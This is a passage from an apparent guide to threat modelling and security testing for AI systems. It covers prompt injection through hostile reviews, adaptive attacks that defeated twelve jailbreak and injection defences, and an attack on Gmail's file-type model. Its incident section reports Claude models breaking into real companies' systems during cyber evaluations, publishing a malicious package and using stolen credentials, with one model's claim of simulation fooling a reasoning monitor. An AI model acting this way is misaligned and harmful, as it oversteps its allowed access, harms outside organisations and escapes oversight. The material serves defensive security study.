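Shapira and colleagues show how to update a score after a developer retrains the model to resist an attack, but they count the success rate twice, which makes retraining look more effective than it is. If retraining reduces an attack's success rate to 30%, they multiply the old score by 0.3, so 6.0 becomes 1.8. But the old score already includes the old success rate. If that rate was 75%, the new score should be 6.0 × 0.3 / 0.75 = 2.4.

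The questionnaire is still a good way to make a team consider access and harm. The team can also use the ranking to start a discussion about one attacker and one system, but its three decimal places are not meaningful.

### Ranking by harm alone

A team that can't estimate likelihood could rank threats by harm alone. This makes most sense for rare, catastrophic attacks. The shop can check its accounts each month to see how often customers obtain false refunds, but it can't learn the frequency of an attack that would bankrupt it the first time. One person might guess that the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year and another might guess 1 in 100,000. Multiplying harm by the second guess could push the threat to the bottom of the list.

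Expected loss is also the same for a guaranteed loss of £1,000 every year and a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 million. A large insurer can reasonably treat the two as equal, but a shop with £200,000 in the bank can't, because the larger loss would bankrupt it.

The main objection to ranking threats by harm alone is that it can't order threats that are equally catastrophic. Suppose three attacks would each bankrupt the shop: a hostile review that makes the assistant leak every customer's records, a malicious update to the model's software, and dangerous advice about gas heaters that an intruder plants in the help pages. All three rank the same, so the team still doesn't know where to start. An equally harmful but very unlikely attack, such as one that requires breaking into three suppliers on the same day, would also rank the same, and people could keep inventing more like it.

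The team does need some information about likelihood, but not necessarily a frequency. It can order the catastrophes by the access, skill and money each requires, and by whether anyone would gain from it. The hostile review comes first if any customer can post one and the assistant can read every order. If the shop installs new versions automatically, the malicious update comes next, because an attacker would have to compromise the supplier first.

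The shop could therefore decide in advance how large a loss it could survive. It would keep every feasible attack that could cause a larger loss near the top of the list, ordered by how easy it is to carry out, and rank the rest by expected loss.

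## Choosing tests from the threat model

Each threat near the top of the ranked list needs a test, and the threat model already contains most of the details needed to design it. The attacker's position and access determine which parts of the system the tester may use, and the attacker's resources determine the number of queries and the time allowed. The attacker's goal defines a successful attack, and the harm it would cause determines the pass mark.

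### From one threat to a test

Suppose the shop's threat model says that a customer who knows the refund rules might spend £25 and a weekend getting the support assistant to pay refunds they aren't owed. The shop expects about ten such customers a year and can absorb £2,000 in losses. As in the earlier example, £25 buys 50 accounts, which can send 1,000 messages before the shop closes them.

| Threat model | Test specification |
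|---|---|
| Position and access: a customer | The tester uses the public chat window, with all the usual filters on, and can't edit orders |
| Knowledge: the refund rules | The team gives the tester the rules and explains how the filters work |
| Resources: £25 and a weekend | The tester may send 1,000 messages from 50 accounts over two days |
| Goal: money | An attempt succeeds only if the refund program pays out |
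| Harm: £2,000 a year across ten attackers | The assistant passes if the tester gets no more than £200, or five refunds of £40 |

Changing any entry in the first column could change the result. OWASP's *AI security testing* gives the example of a hypothetical model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester doesn't use the model's parameters, because an attacker is very unlikely to steal them. Querying the model turns up no harmful input that an attacker could realistically submit. But the threat model describes an experienced machine-learning expert with several days, so the tester also trains a substitute model on a database of horse photographs. An image that fools the substitute also fools the real model and would cause unacceptable harm, so the real model fails the test. If the threat model had described an amateur with an hour, the same model would have passed.

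Under OWASP's criteria, a test fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to submit the attack, but testers shouldn't dismiss a severe result just because it occurred rarely. OWASP also advises testers to run each attack several times and report a success rate, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. Before any hostile test, the shop should check that the assistant refuses ordinary requests that break the rules and pays genuine refunds, since an assistant that refused everyone would also pass the hostile test.

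Microsoft's red team attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, and had tested more than 100 generative AI products by January 2025. It uses a threat model to guide its operations. It attacks complete products because a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) tests only the model. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) also places planning, reconnaissance and mapping the attack surface before any attempt to break in.

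### Tests that don't attack the model

For some threats, attacking the model is the wrong test.

| Threat | Test | The shop fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A customer talks the assistant into false refunds | Attack the assistant through the chat window | The tester gets more than £200 |
| A hostile review makes the assistant leak customers' records | Post test reviews through the ordinary form; separately, request one customer's orders from the database with another customer's login | The assistant sends a record to an outside address, or the database returns the wrong customer's orders |
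| A malicious update reaches the model's software | Put a harmless new version in a private copy of the package index | The server installs it without anyone's approval |
| An intruder plants dangerous heater advice in the help pages | Try to edit a help page from a junior employee's account | The change appears without a second person's approval |
| An employee replaces the model file | Swap the file on a copy of the server, using an engineer's account | The assistant runs the new file, or no log shows who swapped it |

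The last three tests don't involve the model's behaviour. A model that resisted every hostile prompt would still repeat false information from a help page, and it couldn't stop a server from installing a malicious package.

Two tests are needed for the hostile review. The first, which OWASP recommends, checks the database's access rules directly, without going through the language model. The database fails if it returns records that the customer has no right to see, even if the model then declines to use them, because the data have already crossed a trust boundary. The second test checks whether a hostile review can make the assistant leak the current customer's own orders, which the assistant would receive even if the access rules were perfect.

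When the harm is severe, attacking the model may never produce enough evidence for a pass. Suppose the shop will accept at most a 1% chance that someone who posts 200 hostile reviews ever obtains the whole customer database. If each review has an independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)^200 ≤ 0.01

which requires *p* to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. If *n* attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that *p* is below about 3/*n*. The shop would therefore need about 60,000 failed attempts in a row, and even those would say little about an attacker who learns from failures. Checking the database's access rules might take an afternoon and would provide much better evidence.

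### Why a robustness score needs an attacker

Researchers often summarise tests of a model with a robustness score, such as the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under attack. Readers need a description of the attacker to interpret the score, because a model could score 90% against bored customers with five tries each or against experts who had its parameters.

Research on evasion has a well-established rule that developers must state which attacker a defence is meant to stop. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) asks them to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It argues that without these details, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a developer says only that an image classifier "resists manipulation", a critic can refute the claim by painting over the whole image. The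 developer can also dismiss any successful attack as a kind they never meant to stop.

A precise robustness claim states the limits on the attacker. One common measure of robustness is the largest error an attacker can cause by changing an input by at most *ε*, averaged over many inputs. Testers usually can't compute this maximum because there are too many possible changes to check. They use the worst input they can find instead, so a weak attack can make a vulnerable model look robust.

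Averages can also hide weaknesses. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 out of 100 images, with no overlap. The classifier gets 60% right under either attack, but an attacker who can try both will fool it on 80 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack on it fails.

Simple checks can help reveal a faulty attack. Raising *ε*, the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, should make the attack succeed more often, and removing the limit should reduce the model to guessing. If the attack fails these checks, it probably has a fault, and its failure to fool the model is not evidence that the defence works.

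Critics have to respect the stated limit too. If a developer claims that a model resists changes up to size 1.5, an attack of size 3 doesn't refute the claim, although it may show that the claim has little practical value. For the shop, a test that gives the tester the company's passwords would show nothing about what customers with only a chat window could do.

### What adaptive tests found

In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Carlini and colleagues considered other tests very limited in use, but many developers of defences for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks.

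In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and none of the 12 was robust.

| Type of defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions (3 defences) | The prompt marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request or tells the model to resist harmful requests | Over 95% succeeded against all three |
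| Training on known attacks (3) | The model learns from examples of earlier attacks | 96% and 100% succeeded against two; attacks on the third succeeded in every case tested |
| Filters (4) | A second model looks for hostile inputs or outputs | Over 90% succeeded against three, and 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a secret test to see whether the input has changed the model's task | The attack bypassed one in every case; 76% to 95% succeeded against the other |

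In most of these tests, the attacker was a program that proposed inputs, measured how close each came to success, and used the best ones to propose more. The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that use extra instructions. The defences had not changed, so the difference in success rates came from the attacker.

Knowledge of a defence can raise an attack's success rate. The attack succeeded 76% of the time when the program had no information about the hidden check and 95% of the time when it had information about how the check worked.

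More than 500 people competed online to break the defences. In a subset of the tests, the program succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. This doesn't mean that a typical participant could break every defence.

These percentages don't predict how often the shop's customers would succeed. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. The program attacking the filters could also see their confidence scores, which a shop would normally hide. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

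The results do show that a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security. NIST found the same problem with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The upgraded version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but attacks succeeded far more often when testers developed new ones for it. The shop's tester should therefore know how the filters work and change tactics after each failure, but stop after 1,000 messages.

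### The test of Gmail's malware scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the part of Gmail that checks attachments for malicious software. Most of the researchers worked for Google, so they could follow the process from defining the attacker to repairing the system.

Running every advanced scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then identifies the file type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. A small neural network called Magika helps identify the type from at most 1,536 bytes of the file. Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could have downloaded them and carried out a white-box attack.

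The assumed attacker has working malware that doesn't match any known sample and wants Gmail to deliver it. The attacker alters a few bytes so that Magika misidentifies the file's type and Gmail sends the file to the wrong scanner. The altered file must still work as malware.

The researchers first ignored that last condition and tried the attack on 1,130 files of 113 types. Changing five bytes fooled Magika about 90% of the time. They then took seven common formats and changed only bytes that don't affect what the file does. They needed to change 13 bytes to reach a 90% success rate, and every file eventually fooled Magika. Finally, with permission from the Gmail team, they emailed an altered malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

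The 90% figure describes attacks on Magika, while the evidence about the complete Gmail system comes from that one PDF. The researchers also had to remove the file's ".pdf" extension to get past Gmail's other checks, and some recipients' computers might not open a file without it.

For the repair, the researchers assumed a different attacker, who no longer has the parameters Gmail uses but can train substitutes on similar data. They tried several defences:

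- Retraining the model from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of ten-byte changes from about 90% to 35%. Attackers could recover most of the loss by training more substitutes.
- Training the model on altered files made small changes less effective, but reduced its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, or below 90% in the strongest version.
- Scrambling the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them worked best. Even an attacker with 512 substitutes succeeded only 20% of the time after changing 50 bytes.

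Google now uses the third defence in Gmail. It adds less than a microsecond per file.

The 90% and 20% figures describe attackers with different access, so some of the improvement came from no longer using the public parameters rather than from the scrambling. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the private model and its key, or by sending the model a very large number of queries. Carlini and colleagues had accepted defences that rely on a secret if the owner can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it. Replacing this key presumably requires retraining the model, which is harder than changing a password.

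The Gmail researchers also respond to Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that real attackers rarely use gradients. They agree that gradients are rarely the easiest method, but argue that this case is an exception. Malware authors usually have to disguise what their program does, which is laborious, whereas a gradient can identify a few bytes that send the program to the wrong scanner. The researchers don't report any criminals using the method, but their results show that it could be practical, which is reason enough to test a publicly available model that helps guard a valuable system.

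### Tests need a threat model too

A security test is an attack, so it can harm people who aren't involved in it. If the shop's tester posts a hostile review on the live website, the assistant may read it while helping a real customer and send that customer's orders to the tester. The team should therefore write a threat model for the test too.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests, built by an outside company, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find hidden text. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

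Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three that the company found:

- The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used stolen credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure.
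- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise with only fictional scenarios can seem low-risk. An inventory of the exercise's own assets would have listed nothing worth protecting, because the assets at risk belonged to outside companies. The most important trust boundary was between the exercise and the internet, and nobody had checked it carefully enough. A threat model limited to human attackers would also have omitted the danger, because no person was attacking those companies.

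In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything was simulated. After learning more, it concluded in September that the models had also misread or disregarded evidence that the systems were real, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the connection might have been enough if the July explanation had been right, but the September explanation means that testers should also plan for a model that does harm when a connection is open by mistake.

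In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks testers to check the isolation before each evaluation and to confirm that the task has a solution, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another. Testers should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the connection turns out to work. If the prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and the connection works, the false statement may lead the model to treat real websites as simulated.

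Anthropic also wants a monitor that can stop a test while it is running. When it tested new monitors on the old incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A monitor should therefore check network traffic as well as what the model writes.

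In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It gives ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents, including verifying containment before restarting an agent and notifying the people affected. Its definition of an incident covers breaches of both implicit and explicit limits, so a tester can't dismiss an incident just because the instructions didn't forbid what the agent did.

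The shop can avoid most of the danger by testing a copy of its system with invented customers and a dummy payment account. But OWASP advises testers to use the same model, permissions and settings as the live system, and a copy may differ in ways nobody notices. The shop could test everything except payments on the copy, then check the live payment connection with a 1p refund to its own account.

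### Threats that nobody listed

Anthropic had not anticipated these incidents in its tests before release. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and was impossible to solve within the exercise's limits. It has since added one but expects that other gaps remain.

A team that takes its tests only from a threat model will not test for attacks missing from it. A team that relied on FRAME's list of attacks, for example, would never test for prompt injection. A long, well-organised test report can make the problem worse by giving the impression that the team has considered everything.

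The usual remedy is to reserve some time for open-ended testing. The shop might set aside one day in five for a tester who has the asset inventory and access to the system but not the list of threats. An outsider may do this better than someone who helped write the threat model. NIST, the security company Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers studied a much larger example, a public competition in which participants tried to invent new ways to hijack agents.

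Open-ended testing can't show that the threat model lists every threat. If the tester finds nothing, the shop has learned only that one person with certain skills found nothing in a day. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, warn that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer. The shop should therefore use the open-ended day to add to its threat model, and base its pass marks on tests with a stated attacker.

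OWASP also recommends deciding in advance how much of the system to test, then reporting any untested threat or component as a finding. If the shop ran out of time to check who can edit its help pages, it should note this in the report next to the test results, because the owner may otherwise assume the help pages passed.

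## Choosing controls from the threat model

After a failed test, a team has to choose a control. Making the model harder to fool is often expensive, and a change elsewhere in the system may stop the same attacker for less money. The threat model helps the team choose because it records each attacker's goals, access and resources.

### Four things a control can do

A control can remove the attacker's access, make an attack harder or more expensive, limit the harm of a successful attack, or help the owner detect and respond to it. The last column below draws on safeguards for model weights that Anthropic (2026) lists in its plans dating from October 2024.

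| Function | The shop's assistant | A laboratory's model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remove access | The assistant can open only the current customer's orders | No employee has permanent access to the weights |
| Raise the cost | Every new account needs a payment card | Temporary access takes a hardware key, a stated reason and a colleague's approval |
| Limit the harm | Large refunds need staff approval | Separate compartments keep one break-in from exposing everything |
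| Detect and respond | Five refunds in an hour trigger an alert, and staff suspend payments | Fake weights act as a trap, since honest employees have no reason to open them |

Removing access is the most reliable of the four, but it can also remove features customers need. For example, an assistant without access to any orders can't tell customers where their parcels are. Making attacks harder often means combining several obstacles, as Facebook does against spam. Detection helps only if somebody can act in time. The malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March 2026 were available for about two and a half hours, so a weekly review of alerts would have come too late.

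### How motive affects the choice

An attacker who wants money has an expected gain of *p* × *V* − *C*, which the owner can try to push below zero. In the earlier example, a fraudster used a script to request £400 refunds from the shop's assistant at 5p per attempt, with a 1% chance of success. Suppose the shop sends every refund above £5 to a member of staff, who rejects the false ones. The average payoff per attempt falls from £4 to at most 5p, which only covers the cost of the attempt. The fraudster has no reason to continue, although the model is as easy to fool as before. Altering answers to make them less useful to distillers follows the same reasoning.

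A saboteur may continue an attack after it stops being profitable. A former employee who wants to destroy the shop's order records will stop only when the attack takes more money, skill or patience than they have. The shop should therefore close the employee's account on the day they leave and keep backups that no single account can delete.

Cost also deters states less. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An intelligence service that used the flaw in 50 operations would spend an average of $10,000 on each, and using it once more would cost very little.

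### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should not start by making their models robust, meaning hard for an attacker to subvert. They think attacks on models are rare for the average company, robust training is expensive, and controls outside the model often work better.

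An ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000 to train, by one estimate, and robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation. A model that costs $1,000 to train could therefore cost $100,000 to train robustly, and a company would pay that again each time it retrained the model. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore weak patterns that are useful for prediction but easy to exploit.

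Raff and colleagues compare the two kinds of model with a simple formula. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy lost by making it robust, and *q* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as it gets anything else wrong. The average cost per input is then

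ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*q*

robust model: *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*q*(1 − *A* + *z*)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, a robust model breaks even when *z* = *qA*, where *z* is the accuracy it loses, *q* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *A* is the original model's accuracy. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust version is worthwhile only if its accuracy stays above 94.05%. Google's file-type model, whose accuracy fell from 99% to 97% after training on altered files, would break even only if about one file in 50 were an attack.

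The extra training cost makes the robust model even harder to justify. If that cost is 5p per input and the model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, the expense is worthwhile only if each error costs more than about £11, or 5p ÷ (0.0095 − 0.005).

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake. If it costs ten times as much, the robust model in the first example breaks even at about 86% accuracy instead of 94%, before training costs. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. Their formula therefore supports a robust model for some banks, even though they recommend against one for most companies.

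### Eight cases

To check their argument, Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. They left out incidents with no independent account and those, such as Tay, that people carried out entirely by hand, without algorithms.

| Case | What happened | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus software | Researchers added text associated with approved programs to malware | A robust model |
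| Translation service | Researchers copied its translations for one pair of languages | None needed, since copying every pair would take over 5,000 such attacks |
| Face recognition service | A badly configured server exposed its training data and code | An offline archive, a watermarked working copy and less detailed answers, with a robust model as a second defence |
| Patterned hat | Researchers used a printed patch to avoid recognition | Crop out the patch, or have a person look at the picture |
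| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy from information the filter left in emails, then used it to evade the filter | None needed, since other parts of the system still worked |
| Chinese tax fraud | Criminals passed face checks with videos made from stolen portraits | Fingerprints, or registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Google search | Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its results | None needed, since Google kept its dominance |
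| Voice log-in | Researchers played a sound that made the system accept the wrong speaker | Accept only registered devices |

A robust model is the main remedy only for Cylance, which sold its software to home users, so anyone could reverse-engineer it. In the tax case, a different control looks much cheaper than a better face recognition model. In-person registration seems safer than a fingerprint check, because a phone that can fake a camera feed might also fake a fingerprint reading.

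The cases are weak evidence about what criminals do, because researchers carried out five of the eight attacks. Nobody tested the suggested controls against an attacker who had adapted to them. ATLAS has also grown considerably since then.

Some of the paper's judgments about likelihood now look wrong. Raff and colleagues considered model theft unrealistic because a thief could more easily build their own model, but several companies that build their own models have since been accused of distilling Claude on a huge scale. Raff and colleagues also expected poisoning to require changing a lot of data, but 250 documents were enough in the later experiments on language models.

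### Controls outside the model

The controls that Raff and colleagues propose are still useful where a company can decide who sends inputs and what happens to the outputs.

- **Signed labels:** The company cryptographically signs each training example together with its label, which would also close the gap in Light-source's sensor data. An attacker must then corrupt the example before anyone labels it or get a job as a labeller. Asking several people to label each example makes the second route harder.
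- **Privacy noise:** Differential privacy adds randomness that limits what anyone can infer about a single record. It works better if the company first merges rare categories into "other", because unusual records are the hardest to hide.
- **Restricted use:** The company asks for a payment card or a registered device before the model gives an answer, or adds fixed rules that the model can't override. Regular retraining can also make an attack stop working before the attacker has profited from it.
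- **Audits:** Staff carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions and look for customers whose behaviour doesn't fit their stated purpose.

An audit also helps estimate the share of inputs that are attacks, which is used in the cost formula. If staff check 3,000 random inputs and find no attacks, the company can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.1% of inputs. At 95% accuracy and equal costs, a robust model would then be worth building only if it lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. These figures assume that staff recognise attacks when they see them.

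Raff and colleagues recommend work on robust models for governments, for companies whose models offer attackers a large reward, and for suppliers whose models end up in other firms' products. They expect more companies to need it eventually, because attackers will start attacking the models themselves once ordinary security improves.

### Language-model agents

Agents are a hard case for this argument because they are designed to read text from outsiders. The shop can ask customers for a payment card, but its assistant also reads product reviews and web pages. An agent that read only trusted text would be useless for many tasks.

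A rare attack on an agent can also be very costly. Suppose that once in every 10,000 requests, a hostile review makes the shop's assistant leak every customer's address, at a cost of £500,000. That averages £50 per request. If the assistant gets 5% of ordinary requests wrong, at £2 per mistake, those mistakes average 10p per request. The formula would therefore favour a robust model even if that model got most ordinary requests wrong.

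But the formula assumes that the company can buy a model that resists attacks, and nobody has shown how to build a language model that does. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested three defences that trained the model on known attacks, and all three failed. So the paper's advice not to rely on a robust model is still good for agents, even if attacks aren't rare, because paying for robustness doesn't reliably stop them.

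The most useful controls for agents limit what the model's output can do. The shop could stop the assistant from sending anything to outside addresses once it has read a review. A £100 daily limit on refunds that staff haven't approved would cap losses from false ones at £700 a week, however clever the prompt, though honest customers would sometimes wait longer for their money.

These limits don't help when the answer itself does the harm. A hidden instruction can make the assistant recommend the wrong heater or give dangerous advice about using it, and the assistant needs no special permission to do either. For those threats, the shop has to filter what the assistant reads, check its answers, or keep it away from the subject. A model that resists most simple attacks is still worth having, as long as the shop doesn't rely on that resistance to prevent a catastrophe.

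### RAND's attackers and security levels

For a company that develops large models, the weights may be the most valuable asset. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND's report on protecting weights draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal them, including guessing passwords and bribing staff. It defines five classes of attacker and a security level (SL) to match each.

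| Class and level | The attacker | A control that first appears at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Log-ins that require more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort or attacking opportunistically | Weights stored only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | A programme to detect insider threats |
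| 4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations, which they can carry out more than 100 times a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in production use |

RAND classifies operations as well as organisations, so the same intelligence service could fall into class 2 when it scans the internet for easy targets and class 5 when its government wants one particular model.

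The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the weights being large. If they take up two terabytes, an intruder with a connection that carries 1.25 gigabytes a second could copy them in under half an hour. If a device limited the connection to one megabyte a second, the copy would take about 23 days, which gives the owner time to notice. One megabyte holds well over 100,000 words of English, so the limit would leave room for many customers' answers.

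Software could impose the same limit, but an intruder who controlled the server could switch it off. At level 4, RAND therefore no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware to enforce the most critical protections. Some of the experts thought this control would prevent theft with little inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use.

They also disagreed about the top levels. Some considered level 3 enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a class 5 operation. RAND calls level 5 "currently not possible". The levels are informed opinion about what each attacker can do, and RAND does not specify which models need which level.

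*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to the methods that make a model better. Someone can pass on such a method in a short conversation, so limiting connection speed would hardly help. The main control is to divide knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the framework's top two levels, a company might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication.

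The leading laboratories seem to be well short of level 4. In a Financial Times story from 4 December, two people familiar with the matter put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (cited in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below level 3. The difference matters because a company below level 3 may also be unable to stop a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee.

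### Attackers that a policy leaves out

Some developers publish which attackers their security is meant to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists them for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards first activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard concerns the theft of model weights.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
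| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees without access to the systems that process the weights | Employees who have that access or can request it, and employees whom a state has compromised |

The last row makes the standard narrower than it first appears. The standard includes "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but a footnote excludes those best placed to steal the weights. RAND's level 3 has no such exception.

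Anthropic excluded more insiders from its threat model in the same month that it activated the safeguards. It explained that the main danger at this level was many people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft was. Theft may be less likely, but a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model that the company couldn't take back.

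Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to such models.

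For models that could automate AI research, the industry recommendation calls for defending against top-tier states and malicious insiders, including a company's chief executive. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research projects but does not guarantee the result. The 2025 version of its policy had required protection against state-level theft for models that dramatically accelerated AI development.

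The European Union asks developers for a similar statement in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under the code's security goal, ASIS reports, a developer must specify the threat actors that its protections are meant to stop. The code also includes particular controls, such as a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's parameters. A regulator can then compare the controls with the stated attackers and ask why a likely attacker is missing.

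### Should a company leave out states?

The obvious objection to Anthropic's 2025 list is that it left out states, the most likely thieves. A state can afford the computers needed to run a stolen model and has military and commercial uses for it, whereas a criminal might struggle to do more than demand a ransom. The alleged distillation campaigns by Chinese companies aren't theft of the weights, but they suggest that such models are valuable to rivals.

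Anthropic's original answer was that it expected its tests to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the harm such attackers could already do. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain little from a model that helps beginners. But this answer doesn't cover a state that wants to save the cost of training, or one that passes the weights to a group without its own scientists.

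Anthropic (2026) reports that it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but that stronger protections might be impossible without collective action. It cites RAND's view that security level 5 would probably require help from the national security community. The current policy adds that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

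This is a good reason not to promise level 5, but a weaker one for level 4. RAND expects level 4 to be expensive and inconvenient but doesn't call it impossible, and some of its measures, such as better-isolated storage, could help before a company has adopted the rest. Theft is also no less likely or harmful because it is hard to prevent. A company that can't protect a model from states can still delay training it, or delete the weights, as Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for if the company couldn't meet a required standard by other means.

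When buying controls, a company can reasonably leave targeted attacks by states out of scope, as long as it records them in the threat model as an accepted risk and states who would bear the loss. A small company that makes this choice mostly risks its own business and its customers' data. But if someone steals the weights of a model that can help build weapons, much of the harm could fall on people who had no part in the decision to accept that risk.

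## A worked threat model for a bank

This example uses a fictional bank with two machine-learning systems. A card-fraud detector approves or refuses online purchases, and a chat assistant in the bank's app answers customers' questions about their transactions. Numbers without a named source are invented.

### Assets and boundaries

The bank has to protect its customers' transaction records and its own money, since it refunds customers when someone misuses their cards. Customers also trust what appears in the bank's app, and a criminal could exploit that trust. The fraud detector's weights are valuable mainly because a criminal could use them to find fraudulent purchases that the detector would approve. The bank also has to keep approving honest purchases, because a detector that refused every purchase would stop all fraud but ruin the bank.

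| Flow across a boundary | Who can influence the data | What the data can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase request to the detector | Anyone with a card's details | Whether the bank pays |
| Payment description to the assistant | Anyone who sends the customer money | What the customer reads in the app |
| Customer's question to the assistant | The customer | That customer's answer |
| Past purchases to the training program | Cardholders, shops and thieves | All future decisions about purchases |

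The team also writes down its assumptions. The assistant uses the customer's permissions, so it can't open anyone else's records. It also can't move money. Only the fraud team can read the detector's weights. Poisoning is out of scope for now, because the detector trains only on purchases at least six months old, and by then customers have disputed most of the fraudulent ones.

Applying STRIDE to these flows would produce a long list of threats. This example covers three: small purchases on stolen cards, hostile text in payment descriptions, and an attempt to copy the detector.

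### A thousand stolen cards

The attacker is a criminal who buys stolen card details and wants money. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the data about a purchase into three parts according to the criminal's access. The criminal controls some of the data, such as the amount, and knows other data, such as the card number. The criminal usually doesn't know the card's purchase history, which the detector compares with each new purchase.

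Lunghi and colleagues assume that the criminal doesn't know the system's weights, which change over time. The criminal can't practise, because every attempt is a real purchase and a refused one may get the card blocked. But the purchase doesn't have to look normal to a person, since investigators see only the few transactions that the system marks as most suspicious.

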